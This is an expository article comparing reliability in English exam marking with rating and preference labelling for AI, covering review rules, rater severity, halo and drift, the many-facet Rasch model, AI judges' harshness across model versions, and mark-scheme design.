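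A reviewer first looks for administrative mistakes, such as an unmarked answer, and then decides whether the question has only right and wrong marks. If it does, the reviewer corrects any wrong mark. If it calls for judgement, the reviewer may change the mark only if the original examiner broke a clear rule or judged unreasonably, for example by being far stricter than a trained examiner should be. A reviewer who would have given the war essay 12 must therefore leave the mark at 11, even if the candidate is one mark short of a higher grade.

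In the past, reviewers who knew that a candidate was probably near a grade boundary tended to "look for" marks, according to research described in Ofqual's *How do we achieve fairness in exams* (2019). The higher mark was often as defensible as the original, but candidates who did not ask for a review had no chance of getting it.

*Exam appeals* (2021), from the higher education think tank HEPI, calls the wording of the rule a fundamental contradiction. The wording is somewhat awkward, because if 11 and 12 are equally legitimate, the only thing in favour of 11 is that it came first. The rule treats candidates who ask for a review the same as those who don't, but it does so by letting every candidate's mark depend on which examiner happened to mark their work first.

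Reviewers also found the rule hard to follow. Howard and Black (2017), in *Evaluation of Reviews of Marking and Moderation 2016*, checked 175 reviewed scripts in mathematics, biology and English literature. For each paper, experienced reviewers and independent subject experts worked in pairs, then as a group, to agree what mark a proper review would have produced. The group agreed on the same total as the original review for 28% of the scripts. For another 38%, both the group and the original reviewer had changed the mark, but to different totals. For 20%, the original reviewer had changed a mark that contained no error, and for 2% had missed an error. The group could not agree on a mark for the remaining 12%, most of which were English literature scripts.

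These rates do not represent all reviews, because Howard and Black deliberately chose few scripts whose marks had stayed the same. Even so, Ofqual's *Distinguishing between marking errors and differences of opinion* (2017) is generous in describing reviewers as following the rules in a "clear majority" of cases and making needless changes in only a "small number". For whole scripts, reviewers followed the rules in a majority of cases only if one includes the 38% where the original reviewer was right to change the mark but arrived at a different total.

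Howard and Black also surveyed about 1,250 reviewers. Most understood the principle, but about half said they would give a candidate the benefit of the doubt where the original examiner had not, which the rule forbids because it replaces one legitimate mark with another.

### What the 2025 reviews can show

Schools challenged 4.6% of the 6.5 million GCSE, AS and A-level grades awarded in summer 2025, and the boards changed 1.1% of all grades, according to Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025). Nearly all the changes were upwards. At GCSE, the boards raised 24.1% of the challenged grades and lowered less than 0.1%, although about 30% of the changes to marks were reductions. Schools mostly challenging grades just below a boundary would explain this difference, because gaining a mark there can raise the grade while losing one has no effect on it. The GCSE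 grade that schools challenged most often was a 3, one below the grade that students need for many courses and jobs.

Single-mark changes made up 44% of the changes to GCSE marks. Howard and Black considered a one-mark change unlikely to be the correction of an error in subjects that rely on judgement, although officially every changed mark is a corrected error. The statistics do not show how many of these changes replaced one legitimate mark with another.

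A low rate of change is just as hard to interpret. Reviewers changed the mark in 17% of 42,700 reviews of one AQA English language paper, compared with 76% of 235 reviews of an AQA economics paper. It is difficult to prove that a judgement about an essay was unreasonable, so the rule itself may keep the English figure down even if the marking was no more reliable.

Dennis Sherwood, a consultant who campaigns for more reliable grades, calculates in *What Ofqual's new exam data reveals about grading errors* (2025) that reviewers changed 38.8% of the marks they checked, and asks how many errors remain in the 97.1% of marks they did not check. The statistics don't show this. Reviewers changed about 1.1% of all marks, so if every change corrected a real error, at least 1.1% of marks were wrong. The true figure could be much higher, but the 38.8% rate can't be applied to all marks because schools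 choose which ones to challenge. To find out, an exam board would have to review a random sample of unchallenged scripts.

### Are a quarter of grades wrong?

Sherwood (2019), in *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. That's the good news…*, warns that colleges and employers make life-changing decisions based on wrong grades. Critics often support such claims with Ofqual's estimates of how likely a candidate is to get the definitive grade. For instance, FE Week's *GCSE re-sits wrong grades drain students and resources* starts with the 120,026 students who got grade 3 in GCSE English. It takes the chance of a definitive grade to be 61%, treats the other 39% of grades as wrong, and assumes that half of those should have been higher. It concludes that about 23,400 students would not have needed to resit if a senior examiner had marked their papers. In August 2026, The Observer's *Nearly 40,000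 pupils forced to resit GCSE English* reported new research with a larger figure.

Ofqual rejects the word "wrong", arguing in its *Response to Sunday Times story about A level grades* (2019) that more than one grade may legitimately reflect the same performance. In *11 things we know about marking and 2 things we don't …yet* (2019), Ofqual's research director, Beth Black, gives the example of an essay on the border between "clear knowledge" and "detailed knowledge". If some examiners give it 7 and others 8, it is hard to call either mark an error. Black adds that this does not make every mark legitimate, and that exam boards should try to narrow the range.

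Sherwood asks why, in that case, the certificate shows only one grade. Black discusses reporting a score with a margin instead, such as 173 plus or minus 4. When Ofqual consulted on the idea before reforming GCSEs in 2013, 84% of respondents wanted to keep grades. Colleges would probably also set their own cut-offs on any new scale.

Ofqual is right that a different grade is not necessarily a wrong one, and the claim that a quarter of grades are wrong ignores this. But Sherwood is right that the consequences for the student are the same either way. A student who misses a college place because they got a 3 when a 4 would have been equally legitimate has been unlucky. Neither side can say how much of the disagreement is legitimate, because boards record one definitive mark for each seed item and, as Rhead and colleagues acknowledge, no other acceptable marks.

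### Labels with no preference behind them

A person labelling data for AI may have no view at all, a possibility that hardly arises in exam marking. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, draws on decades of research on opinion surveys. In a classic 1964 study, people answered the same political questions months apart, and on some issues their answers were close to random. Many had no opinion, but answered anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists have also found that people often construct a preference on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind.

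Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in two collections of ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, they found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two very similar exchanges. In 20% of these, the ratings were at least 15 points apart. They then judged the cause of each of the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt and response were identical.

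The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases (57%) to a lack of any real preference. For example, one labeller had rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers attributed another 14 cases to preferences made up on the spot. In one of these, a labeller rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West was a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. Four cases looked like confusion or careless reading, and only one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. The 57% figure is a poor guide to labels in general, since the researchers had already excluded everyone who was consistent.

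The other collection, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 71% of paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request phrased as a plan to maximise power.

More consistent labellers rated prompts as about 13 points more harmful on average, and leaving out the less consistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not random noise that averages out. They may be right, but part of the effect has a simpler explanation. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so harsh labellers will tend to look reliable on this measure. Filtering by consistency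 could then remove much of the range of opinion and leave mostly strict labellers.

The evidence is also weaker for pairwise preferences than for ratings. A person who has no fixed idea of what 50 out of 100 means may still reliably choose the better of two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons reflect stable preferences, especially when one response is clearly better. Their argument is strongest for subtle or value-laden pairs, where labellers must choose even if they have no view.

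Labellers can also disagree consistently because they interpret the instructions differently. One may understand "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another practical. Each will give the same answers next week, so a repeat test will not reveal that they are answering different questions. This is close to what happened with the English mark schemes, and the remedy is to define the term. A developer that mistakes these different interpretations for a difference in values may build separate models for people who would have agreed under clearer instructions.

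### Where one correct answer makes sense

The exam idea of one correct mark applies well to factual accuracy. If a response gives the wrong year for a battle, a labeller who prefers it for its accuracy has made a mistake, and a majority vote would not change that. The idea also applies to most instructions. The museum curator who asked for five artefacts either got five or did not. When labellers disagree on such points, a developer can correct the label, much as an exam reviewer would correct the mark on a question where marks are either right or wrong.

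Vaguer instructions are more like essay questions. If a user asks for a short answer, 50 words and 90 words may both be acceptable, but 900 is not. The test for a marking error, whether a careful labeller could reasonably have made that choice, is more useful here than comparison with a single definitive mark.

When labellers judge tone, choosing the sympathetic reply about the presentation is no more a mistake than choosing the brisk one. Labellers may disagree about politics because they hold different values, and about style because they have different tastes. An exam board can still impose one standard in such cases, as the principal examiners in English do, because every candidate for a qualification needs to face the same one. A developer can also impose a standard through prescriptive labelling, such as requiring a neutral tone on political questions, but the labels will then record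 the developer's preference instead of the users'.

Many pairs combine these features. A labeller may choose a warm reply with a factual mistake over a cold but accurate one. A single preference label does not show whether the labeller missed the mistake or noticed it and decided that warmth mattered more. If developers asked about accuracy separately, they could check part of the disagreement.

### Recording a legitimate split

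According to Ghafouri and colleagues, who cite research from 2024 and 2025 on contested preferences, reward models usually learn to predict the majority's choice, and developers often remove the items people disagree on most or give them less weight. The resulting score doesn't show whether people disagreed. Several methods keep more of this information, but each loses something.

A developer can let labellers declare a tie, which gives people with no preference an honest way to answer. Surveys show that adding a "don't know" option can change the results dramatically. But if the developer also records a tie whenever the votes divide evenly, a pair on which nobody has a preference will look the same as one on which labellers have strong, opposing preferences.

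A soft label records the proportion of people who chose each response. If 73 out of 100 labellers choose A, the target is 0.73, and the loss becomes

$$-0.73\log P - 0.27\log(1-P)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the reward model gives to A. As with 100 separate labels, the gap between the scores settles at about 1. With a majority label, the target would be 1, and training on that pair alone would keep pushing the scores apart.

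Soft labels need several people per pair, and a small group gives only a rough estimate of the proportions. If 73% of all labellers would choose A, a group of five will still produce a majority for B about 13% of the time. A soft label also doesn't show why the labellers disagreed. If half the labellers flip coins and 96% of the others prefer A, 73% of all votes will again go to A, although the attentive labellers' votes alone would give a gap of about 3.2.

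Keeping separate scores for different groups preserves more. Suppose that 95% of one group prefer the sympathetic reply, 95% of an equally large group prefer the brisk one, and a third situation has everyone indifferent:

| | Tie or majority vote | Soft label for A | Separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | Tie | 50% | 50% and 50% |
| Two opposed groups | Tie | 50% | 95% and 5% |

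Scoring replies separately for each group would let a model give users the reply their group prefers. However, the developer would have to choose the groups and work out which one each user belongs to. Each group's scores would also be less precise because they would be based on fewer labels, and people within a group may still disagree.

These choices affect how developers check AI judges, the language models that now do much of the comparing. If people split 73 to 27 in favor of A, a judge that picks A will match a randomly chosen person 73% of the time, while two randomly chosen people will match each other only 61% of the time. A judge that always sides with the majority will therefore seem more reliable than a person on such pairs, even though it never represents the other 27%. A judge that picks B will count as wrong, although more than a quarter of people agree with it.

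If the developer wants the judge to reflect the range of opinion, it can compare the judge's probabilities with the soft label. If it only wants to catch unreasonable judgements, it can adapt a method from Howard and Black, who asked their subject experts to list every plausible mark for an answer before any discussion. Labellers could likewise record every rating they would accept, and the judge would be wrong only if its rating fell outside that set. The sets would have to be reasonably narrow, because a labeller who accepts every rating would never count the judge as wrong.

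## Harsh, cautious and drifting raters

Suppose that any mark from 10 to 13 would be reasonable for the page on the First World War. An examiner who gives every answer the lowest reasonable mark never makes a marking error as Ofqual defines it, but those candidates still do worse than candidates with a more generous examiner. Psychologists call such habits rater effects. They don't average out over a rater's work as occasional slips do, but because they repeat, researchers can measure them and sometimes subtract them.

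### Severity, centrality, halo and drift

Severity is the tendency to score low. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009) describes a test of German as a foreign language in which 18 trained specialists rated essays by 307 candidates on four levels, numbered 2 to 5. Adjusted for the quality of the essays each rater received, the harshest rater's average was 3.00 and the most lenient rater's was 4.23, so the choice of rater could change a candidate's score by more than a whole level. Agreement rates did little to reveal this. The two harshest raters chose the same level for 60% of the essays they shared, one of the highest rates among the 14 pairs, because both were harsh.

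Severity seems to matter less in English school exams. *Marker effects and examination reliability* (Baird, Hayes and colleagues, 2013) describes a study in which 40 examiners each marked three history essays by each of 30 GCSE candidates. Differences between candidates accounted for just over 60% of the variation in marks, and differences in severity for 5%. The standard deviation of examiners' severity was therefore a little under 0.3 times that of candidates' attainment. Differences of that size won't make a weak candidate look strong, but they could easily change the grade of someone close to a boundary.

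Centrality is avoiding the ends of the scale. A cautious rater who gives everything a 3, 4 or 5 out of 7 may have a normal average while being generous to the worst work and harsh on the best. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, found it among markers of England's national curriculum tests. In the German test, only one of the 18 raters showed a slight sign of it. The squared gaps between that rater's scores and the predicted scores were about a quarter smaller than normal variation would produce. Unusually predictable scores can also mean that a rater is copying a colleague.

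A halo effect occurs when a rater's impression of one feature, or of the whole piece, influences the scores for other features. An examiner who admires a candidate's vocabulary may also be too kind about the argument. Halo is hard to measure because good writers tend to be good at several things. Researchers therefore estimate what score each criterion should have received, given the essay's overall quality and the rater's severity, and check whether the differences between the actual and expected scores are correlated across criteria. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) did this for the trained human raters of two sets of American school essays. When the human raters were analysed alone, the correlations were 0.07 or less for one set and 0.26 for the other. When AI judges were included in the analysis, the correlations for the same human raters rose to between 0.36 and 0.59. Halo may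 well be common, but figures from different studies are not comparable. Having different examiners mark different answers in a script stops halo from spreading between answers, but not between the criteria for a single answer.

Drift is a change in a rater's standard over time. Some studies find a trend, including one described by Baird and colleagues in which nine out of ten raters became harsher during a week of marking pupils' writing, while the tenth became more lenient. The changes are often small. *Changes in the severity of marking as a function of number of scripts marked* (2009) analysed checks on the markers of England's 2008 English writing test for 14-year-olds. On the shorter task, new markers began about 0.9 of a mark too harsh on average, and by the fifth check they had moved about half a mark towards the correct standard. According to Measurement Incorporated, an American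 test-scoring company, drift between sittings changed students' final scores by less than one point on the reporting scale.

Leckie and Baird found that markers did not generally become harsher or more lenient over time, but the severity of individual markers varied a great deal from one check to the next. This is harder to deal with than a steady trend, because a check on Monday is then a poor guide to Thursday's marks. Severity can also change between years. Baird and colleagues analysed three years of marks from two AS papers and found that examiners' severity was moderately related from one year to another in geography, but not significantly related in psychology. A board that wants to correct for severity therefore can't rely on last year's estimate.

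### The many-facet Rasch model

An average score can't distinguish a harsh rater from a run of weak work. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre set out in 1989, estimates severity and quality together. It extends a model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, and a "facet" is anything that affects the score. For output $n$, criterion $i$ and rater $j$, the formula is

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_k$$

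$P_k$ is the probability that the rater gives a score of $k$, and $P_{k-1}$ is the probability of the score just below. The left-hand side is therefore the log-odds of the higher of two neighbouring scores. It is zero when the two are equally likely. The terms on the right are:

- $\theta_n$, the quality of the output, which makes higher scores more likely
- $\delta_i$, the difficulty of the criterion, since it may be harder to score well for originality than for spelling
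- $\rho_j$, the severity of the rater
- $\tau_k$, the threshold for reaching score $k$ from the score below.

All four use the same unit, the logit. As in the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of one logit raises a probability of 50% to 73%.

Suppose that two raters use a scale from 1 to 7 with thresholds of −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5. The harsh rater has a severity of 1 and the lenient rater has a severity of −1. They both rate a response with a quality of 1, on a criterion with a difficulty of 0. The threshold between 4 and 5 is 1, so for the harsh rater the log-odds of a 5 over a 4 are 1 − 0 − 1 − 1 = −1. If the harsh rater is choosing between those two scores, the probability of a 5 is 27%. For the lenient rater, the log-odds are 1 − 0 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the probability is 73%. Doing the same for every threshold gives the probability of each score:

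| Score | Harsh rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0% |
| 3 | 21% | 1% |
| 4 | 56% | 21% |
| 5 | 21% | 56% |
| 6 | 1% | 21% |
| 7 | 0% | 1% |

The harsh rater will most probably give a 4 and the lenient rater a 5. Working backwards, the best estimate of quality is 1 given either a 4 from the harsh rater or a 5 from the lenient one. If the harsh rater had given a 5, the best estimate would have been 3.

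Nobody knows the severities in advance, so software looks for the combination of qualities, difficulties, severities and thresholds that makes the recorded scores most probable. It can then convert each quality estimate into the score a rater of average severity would have given. One candidate in the German test had an average of 4.33, which rounds to level 4, but a corrected average of 4.84, which rounds to level 5, the highest.

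The basic formula uses the same thresholds for every rater. An analyst can allow for centrality by estimating separate thresholds for each rater. A cautious rater's thresholds are further apart, so it takes a bigger difference in quality to change the score.

Other assumptions of the standard model are harder to relax: that all raters are equally consistent, that a rater is equally harsh on everyone, and that the order of the work makes no difference. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) proposes a version without these restrictions. It even allows for a rater who compares each case with the one before, but it has many more quantities to estimate. Baird and colleagues analysed the AS marks in three ways. The Rasch model showed large differences in severity, while the two other methods showed modest ones. The Rasch model also fitted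 the marks badly, probably because some examiners were harsh only on particular questions or candidates, which the model does not allow for. The large differences it showed are therefore weak evidence that examiners varied much in severity.

### Why raters need to overlap

Suppose Ann and Ben rate responses 1 to 50, Cara and Dev rate responses 51 to 100, and the average score is 4 for the first pair and 5 for the second. Ann and Ben may be harsher, or they may have rated worse responses. Both explanations fit the ratings equally well, because the model's predictions depend only on the difference between quality and severity. If the analyst adds 2 to Ann's and Ben's severities and to the quality of the 50 responses they rated, every prediction stays the same.

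The two groups need something in common, such as a response that Ann and Cara both rate. One shared response makes the calculation possible, but not accurate. With the 7-point scale in the example above, the estimated difference between Ann's and Cara's severities would have a standard error of about 2 logits, equivalent to a whole point on the scale. Sixteen shared responses would reduce this to about 0.5 logits.

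Raters' workloads can overlap without everyone rating everything. In the German test, two raters scored each essay, and an extra rater scored two essays from the workload of each of the other 17. These 34 additional ratings connected all 18 raters, directly or indirectly. Baird and colleagues couldn't use the Rasch model to compare teams of examiners, because each examiner belonged to only one team.

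A developer who has already collected unconnected ratings may still be able to use them if responses were assigned to raters at random. The two sets of responses should then be about equally good on average, so a large difference between the average scores probably comes from the raters. This reasoning doesn't hold if Ann and Ben rated the answers to medical questions and Cara and Dev rated the poems.

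Overlap between raters also shows only their relative harshness. Analysts usually set the average harshness to zero, so if all the raters are too harsh, the corrected scores will still be too low. Analysts need some responses with trusted scores to detect this.

### OpenAI's summary ratings

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the model to ratings from OpenAI's 2020 research on summarisation. OpenAI used these ratings to evaluate finished models, and used separate preference labels for training. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources: 17 language-model set-ups, human writers, and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article.

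For the 371 summaries that at least two people rated, weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. As in the earlier skewed example, kappa understates the raters' agreement because most scores were near the top of the scale. For accuracy, raters gave exactly the same score 68.5% of the time. But three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly harsh. One of the harsh raters, Rater 10, also tended to stay near the middle of the scale.

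Correcting for these habits changed the ranking of the sources. On raw averages, the best language model was T5, which had learned from example summaries, followed by another model trained on examples and then one trained with human feedback. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw scores misrepresented the models, and that some sources looked good only because they had lenient raters.

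This result would be important because it suggests that a developer who trusts raw averages could choose the wrong AI model. However, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate Rasch model for each source and described no step to put the 19 sets of estimates on one scale, so each set has its own zero. If each fit sets the average severity to zero, then zero means the average severity of the people who rated that source, and those people may differ between sources.

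For example, suppose sources A and B both have a quality of 1. A harsh rater (severity 1) and an average rater (severity 0) score A. The same average rater and a lenient one (severity −1) score B.

| | Raters' average severity | True quality | Quality in a separate fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Source B | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Fitting the sources separately sets the average severity to zero in each, so the difference in severity ends up in the quality estimates. Source B then appears to be a whole logit better, which is the kind of error the correction should have removed. The size of a logit can also vary between fits, because the same difference in quality comes out smaller when the ratings are more erratic.

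The zeros of the separate scales would line up if the same people, with the same habits, had rated every source, but then there would have been little to correct. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report that most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they were given. A harsh rater who does this lowers every source's average by a similar amount and barely changes the ranking, so severity can't explain much of the change in ranking if the raters were the same for every source. Their totals don't quite fit this description, since 6,312 ratings for 639 articles is only about ten per article. The raters may therefore have varied more between sources than the description implies, and if they did, the separate scales aren't comparable.

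Something other than severity may also have affected the ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a simpler statistical model with no terms for raters, again separately for each source. Even without those terms, one of the AI models trained with human feedback rose from third to second place.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried a joint model with an extra term for the source, but could not estimate it. This is probably because each summary has only one source, so raising a source's term and lowering the quality of all its summaries by the same amount would leave the predictions unchanged. One alternative is to fit a single model to all the summaries without a source term, then average the quality estimates for each source. A simpler check would be to compare only the scores that one rater gave to summaries of the same article, since that rater's severity cancels out. The evidence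 that OpenAI's raters had different habits is fairly good, because the same people came out as harsh or lenient in many separate fits, but the new ranking is unproven until someone does such a check. The researchers themselves describe the work as a proof of concept.

### AI judges as raters

Language models that score text can also be harsh or inconsistent. They are easier to study than people because a researcher can have every model score every item, so there is no shortage of overlap between raters. Sunkavalli gave 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam to 12 AI judges, each of which scored every essay three times. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged 189 points below them, a range of 219 points. Correlation with human scores, the usual test of an AI judge, would not have revealed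 this difference in harshness, because the correlations were all between 0.47 and 0.56.

The human scores came from essay-correction websites that released little information about their raters, so we can't be sure how harsh the AI judges were by the standards of the real exam. This uncertainty doesn't affect the differences between the judges. Sunkavalli also used American essays scored by two trained people, whose averages differed by about 1% of the scale. The AI judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges tend to have a wider range than two people, but the AI judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much when compared by standard deviation, which is a fairer measure.

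Severity also changed when a developer released a new version of a model:

| Change of version | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Consecutive versions of Claude Sonnet moved in opposite directions, so developers cannot correct for a steady trend. If a developer used Sonnet to monitor the quality of a chatbot's writing and switched from version 4.5 to 4.6, the drop in scores would look like a serious decline even if the chatbot had not changed. Developers cannot always keep the old version, either. The provider withdrew Sonnet 4 partway through the study. The remedy is to have both versions score the same essays. Sunkavalli estimates that 20 essays would reveal each of the four larger shifts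 at least 86% of the time, though the smallest would need about 100. Newer models have since replaced some of these judges, so the severity figures are already dated, but developers still need to make this check when they change versions.

Unlike Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, Sunkavalli found no convincing evidence that correcting for severity changes a ranking. Sunkavalli ranked judges by how well they agreed with people. Several neighbouring judges swapped places after the correction, but chance could explain the swaps. The test could detect only large reversals, so smaller ones remain possible.

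Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared human raters with nine AI models that answered ten questions about each of a set of social media comments, such as whether the comment was insulting or called for violence. All nine models were more inclined to see signs of hatefulness than the median human rater. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four models became significantly less likely to choose answers indicating greater hatefulness. For the most affected model, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of moving up one answer category fell by almost half.

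The models agreed well with one another on the violence question, scoring 0.76 on a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. But the question's thresholds were out of order, meaning its five answers did not work as five steps from less to more hateful. Measuring agreement alone would not have revealed this. Human raters had similar trouble with the genocide question, and the dataset's creators reduced its five answers to two.

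Sachdeva and Boudol also dealt with the problem that undermines the summary ranking. They recognised that the numbers on their two scales, one based on human ratings and the other on AI ratings, were not directly comparable. They therefore shifted one scale until the sentiment question had the same difficulty on both, and then looked at the gaps between questions. This assumes that the sentiment question works the same way for people and models, but they at least state the assumption.

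Separate fits matter less when the aim is only to see whether two groups rank things in the same order, because a correlation does not depend on where each scale has its zero. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used separate fits for people and 17 AI judges who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at 0.37. When Cong and colleagues included only expert humans and the larger AI models, the correlation of the rankings rose to 0.69.

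They then looked at which cases were hard to judge, meaning those where scores were furthest from the model's predictions. The cases people found hard had almost no relationship to the ones AI judges found hard, even with the experts and larger models. AI judges had particular difficulty assessing whether a summary was faithful to the article, while people had more difficulty with coherence. A developer therefore can't assume that the cases AI judges disagree on are the ones that most need a human opinion.

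### Correcting the scores or dealing with the rater

Exam boards had a simple way to correct marks long before they had Rasch models. *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* (2009) describes this correction, called scaling, which boards can use when an examiner's marks differ from the senior examiner's by more than the permitted tolerance. If the examiner is consistent, the board can add or subtract a fixed number of marks over all or part of the mark range. Feedback during marking can make scaling less accurate, because an examiner who hears halfway through that they are too harsh may become more generous, and the same adjustment would then be wrong for the later scripts.

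A rater who is harsh but steady is the best candidate for correction. Dismissing such a rater would waste good information about which essays were better. The German raters mostly fitted this description, since their scores were about as predictable as the model implied despite large differences in severity. The Council of Europe's chapter quotes the language-testing researcher Tim McNamara, who recommended training raters to be consistent with themselves and compensating statistically for any remaining severity.

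Correction also requires enough data. The severity estimate for one German rater with 204 ratings had a standard error of 0.15 logits, while the estimate for another with only 60 ratings had one of 0.30. If a rater's true severity is 0.2 logits, ignoring it leaves an error of 0.2, but subtracting an estimate with a standard error of 0.3 will typically leave a larger one. It is therefore better not to correct for small differences between raters who have given few ratings.

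Differences in severity may be only part of the problem, even when they are large and well measured. Sunkavalli adjusted the AI judges' scores by subtracting their average difference from human scores on 100 essays, which can't help when a judge puts essays in the wrong order. The typical error fell from 191 points to 160, or to 167 when the adjustment used only ten essays. With a pass mark of 600, one harsh judge had originally failed 56% of all the essays when the human scores would have passed them. The adjustment reduced this to 10%, but the judge then passed another 16% that the human scores would have failed.

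Centrality is harder to correct than severity. An analyst can stretch out a cautious rater's scores, but if the rater gave a 5 to both a good response and an excellent one, no calculation will recover the difference. Halo has the same problem, because the rater didn't judge each criterion separately. It is better to change the task. When Sunkavalli had AI judges score each criterion in a separate request, the halo measure fell from 0.31 to 0.16. A developer could also ask one labeller to judge accuracy and another to judge tone.

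Retraining makes most sense when the rater has misunderstood the task, because the size of the error then varies with the response. If a labeller marks down every refusal to answer, including sensible ones, adjusting all their scores by a constant to compensate will unfairly raise the scores of their other responses. Feedback can also help with severity. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, gave team leaders information about their raters during scoring, and the raters moved towards the average over five periods, though some might have done so anyway. Removal is the last resort, for people whose scores remain erratic after retraining. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) also lists rescoring the rater's earlier work, which matters because removing a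 rater doesn't correct the scores they have already given.

Correcting for severity helps when a developer collects ratings of single responses and turns them into pairs, but not when each labeller sees both responses to a prompt and picks one, because severity then has no effect on the label. In the example with the 7-point scale, a harsh rater's 4 and a lenient rater's 5 would become a preference for the second response, although the two are equally good, and a reward model would learn that preference. Correcting the ratings first would prevent this, but only if the labellers have rated enough of the same responses.

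In descriptive labelling, severity may not be an error at all, and subtracting it would replace a labeller's opinion with the group's average.

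## Mark schemes, rubrics and the training of raters

Statistical corrections adjust for raters' habits after the rating is done. Exam boards also try to prevent disagreement beforehand by writing mark schemes that leave examiners less to decide and by training examiners to make the remaining decisions in the same way. AI developers now do much the same when they write rubrics and train labellers.

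### Points and levels

A points-based mark scheme lists what an answer may contain and gives a mark for each item. For a two-mark question about the structures in a fungal cell, it might give one mark each for any two of cell wall, nucleus and mitochondria. It might also include the instructions "ignore 'very small'" and "do not accept chloroplasts". In AQA's science papers, examiners disregard anything marked "ignore", but they withhold the mark for a "do not accept" answer even if the candidate also gives the correct one. A rule like this could have settled the dispute among Morin's biology examiners about the candidate who listed two correct and two wrong features of fungal cells.

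A levels-based mark scheme describes answers of different quality. One for the 16-mark essay on the First World War might look like this:

| Level | Marks | Descriptor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13–16 | Weighs several causes and reaches a supported judgement |
| 3 | 9–12 | Explains more than one cause in detail |
| 2 | 5–8 | Explains one cause simply |
| 1 | 1–4 | Makes basic statements about the war |

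AQA's *Mark scheme* (2024) for a GCSE history paper tells examiners to read and annotate the whole answer, then work up through the levels from the lowest. Each descriptor shows the average performance for its level, so an examiner who chooses Level 3 for the war essay still has to decide between four marks. Schemes of this type often include indicative content, a list of points that candidates might make. AQA tells its science examiners that the list is not exhaustive and that a candidate can get full marks without covering all of it.

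Ofqual's *Standardisation methods, mark schemes, and their impact on marking reliability* (2014), a literature review by the consultancy AlphaPlus, describes how Pollitt and colleagues ranked types of mark scheme. The least useful type gives only "1 mark for suitable answer". A model answer is better, and a list of acceptable answers, perhaps with unacceptable ones too, is better still. The best type also gives the principle behind the list. If the scheme for the fungal cell includes the rule that any structure found in fungal cells earns credit, an examiner can credit "ribosomes" even though the list leaves it out.

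### What goes with agreement

The 2014 review found little detailed research on how mark schemes affect reliability. The broadest evidence is Bramley's 2008 and 2009 work on 38 public exams, which measured how often an examiner and a team leader gave an answer exactly the same mark.

| Feature of the question or mark scheme | Exact agreement |
|---|---|
| Higher maximum mark | Lower |
| More space for the answer, for the same maximum mark | Slightly lower |
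| More creditworthy points than marks | Lower |
| Wrong answers listed | Lower where only one answer is correct, unclear for points-based schemes |
| Extra rules and exceptions | Generally lower where only one answer is correct, often higher for points-based schemes |
| Points instead of levels | Higher for questions worth up to about 10 marks, lower above that |

These are associations, and some may have cause and effect reversed. An exam board is more likely to list wrong answers when it expects candidates to write something ambiguous. The list may therefore be there because the question is hard to mark, and deleting it could make the marking worse.

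The switch at 10 marks is also doubtful. Bramley warned that the long levels-based questions came mostly from a few subjects, and the team leaders could see the examiners' marks. Black, Suto and Bramley later used seed items, which examiners mark without seeing the definitive mark, and found higher agreement with points-based schemes throughout. They also found lower agreement on unusual answers and on answers with crossings-out or writing outside the space provided.

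Small changes to the layout of a levels-based scheme seem to matter little. In 2013 Pinot de Moira compared nine features that varied between one exam board's schemes, including the number of levels, the number of marks in each and whether the lowest level came first. None had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

The most consistent lesson in the Ofqual review is that a mark scheme should be clear and no more complicated than necessary. The schemes for England's English tests for 14-year-olds gave markers four kinds of help: what each question was meant to test, points that pupils might make, descriptions of each level, and example answers. Markers relied mainly on the level descriptions and remained unsure about several key issues. The statement of what the question was testing might have resolved these issues, but it was hard to find among the other guidance.

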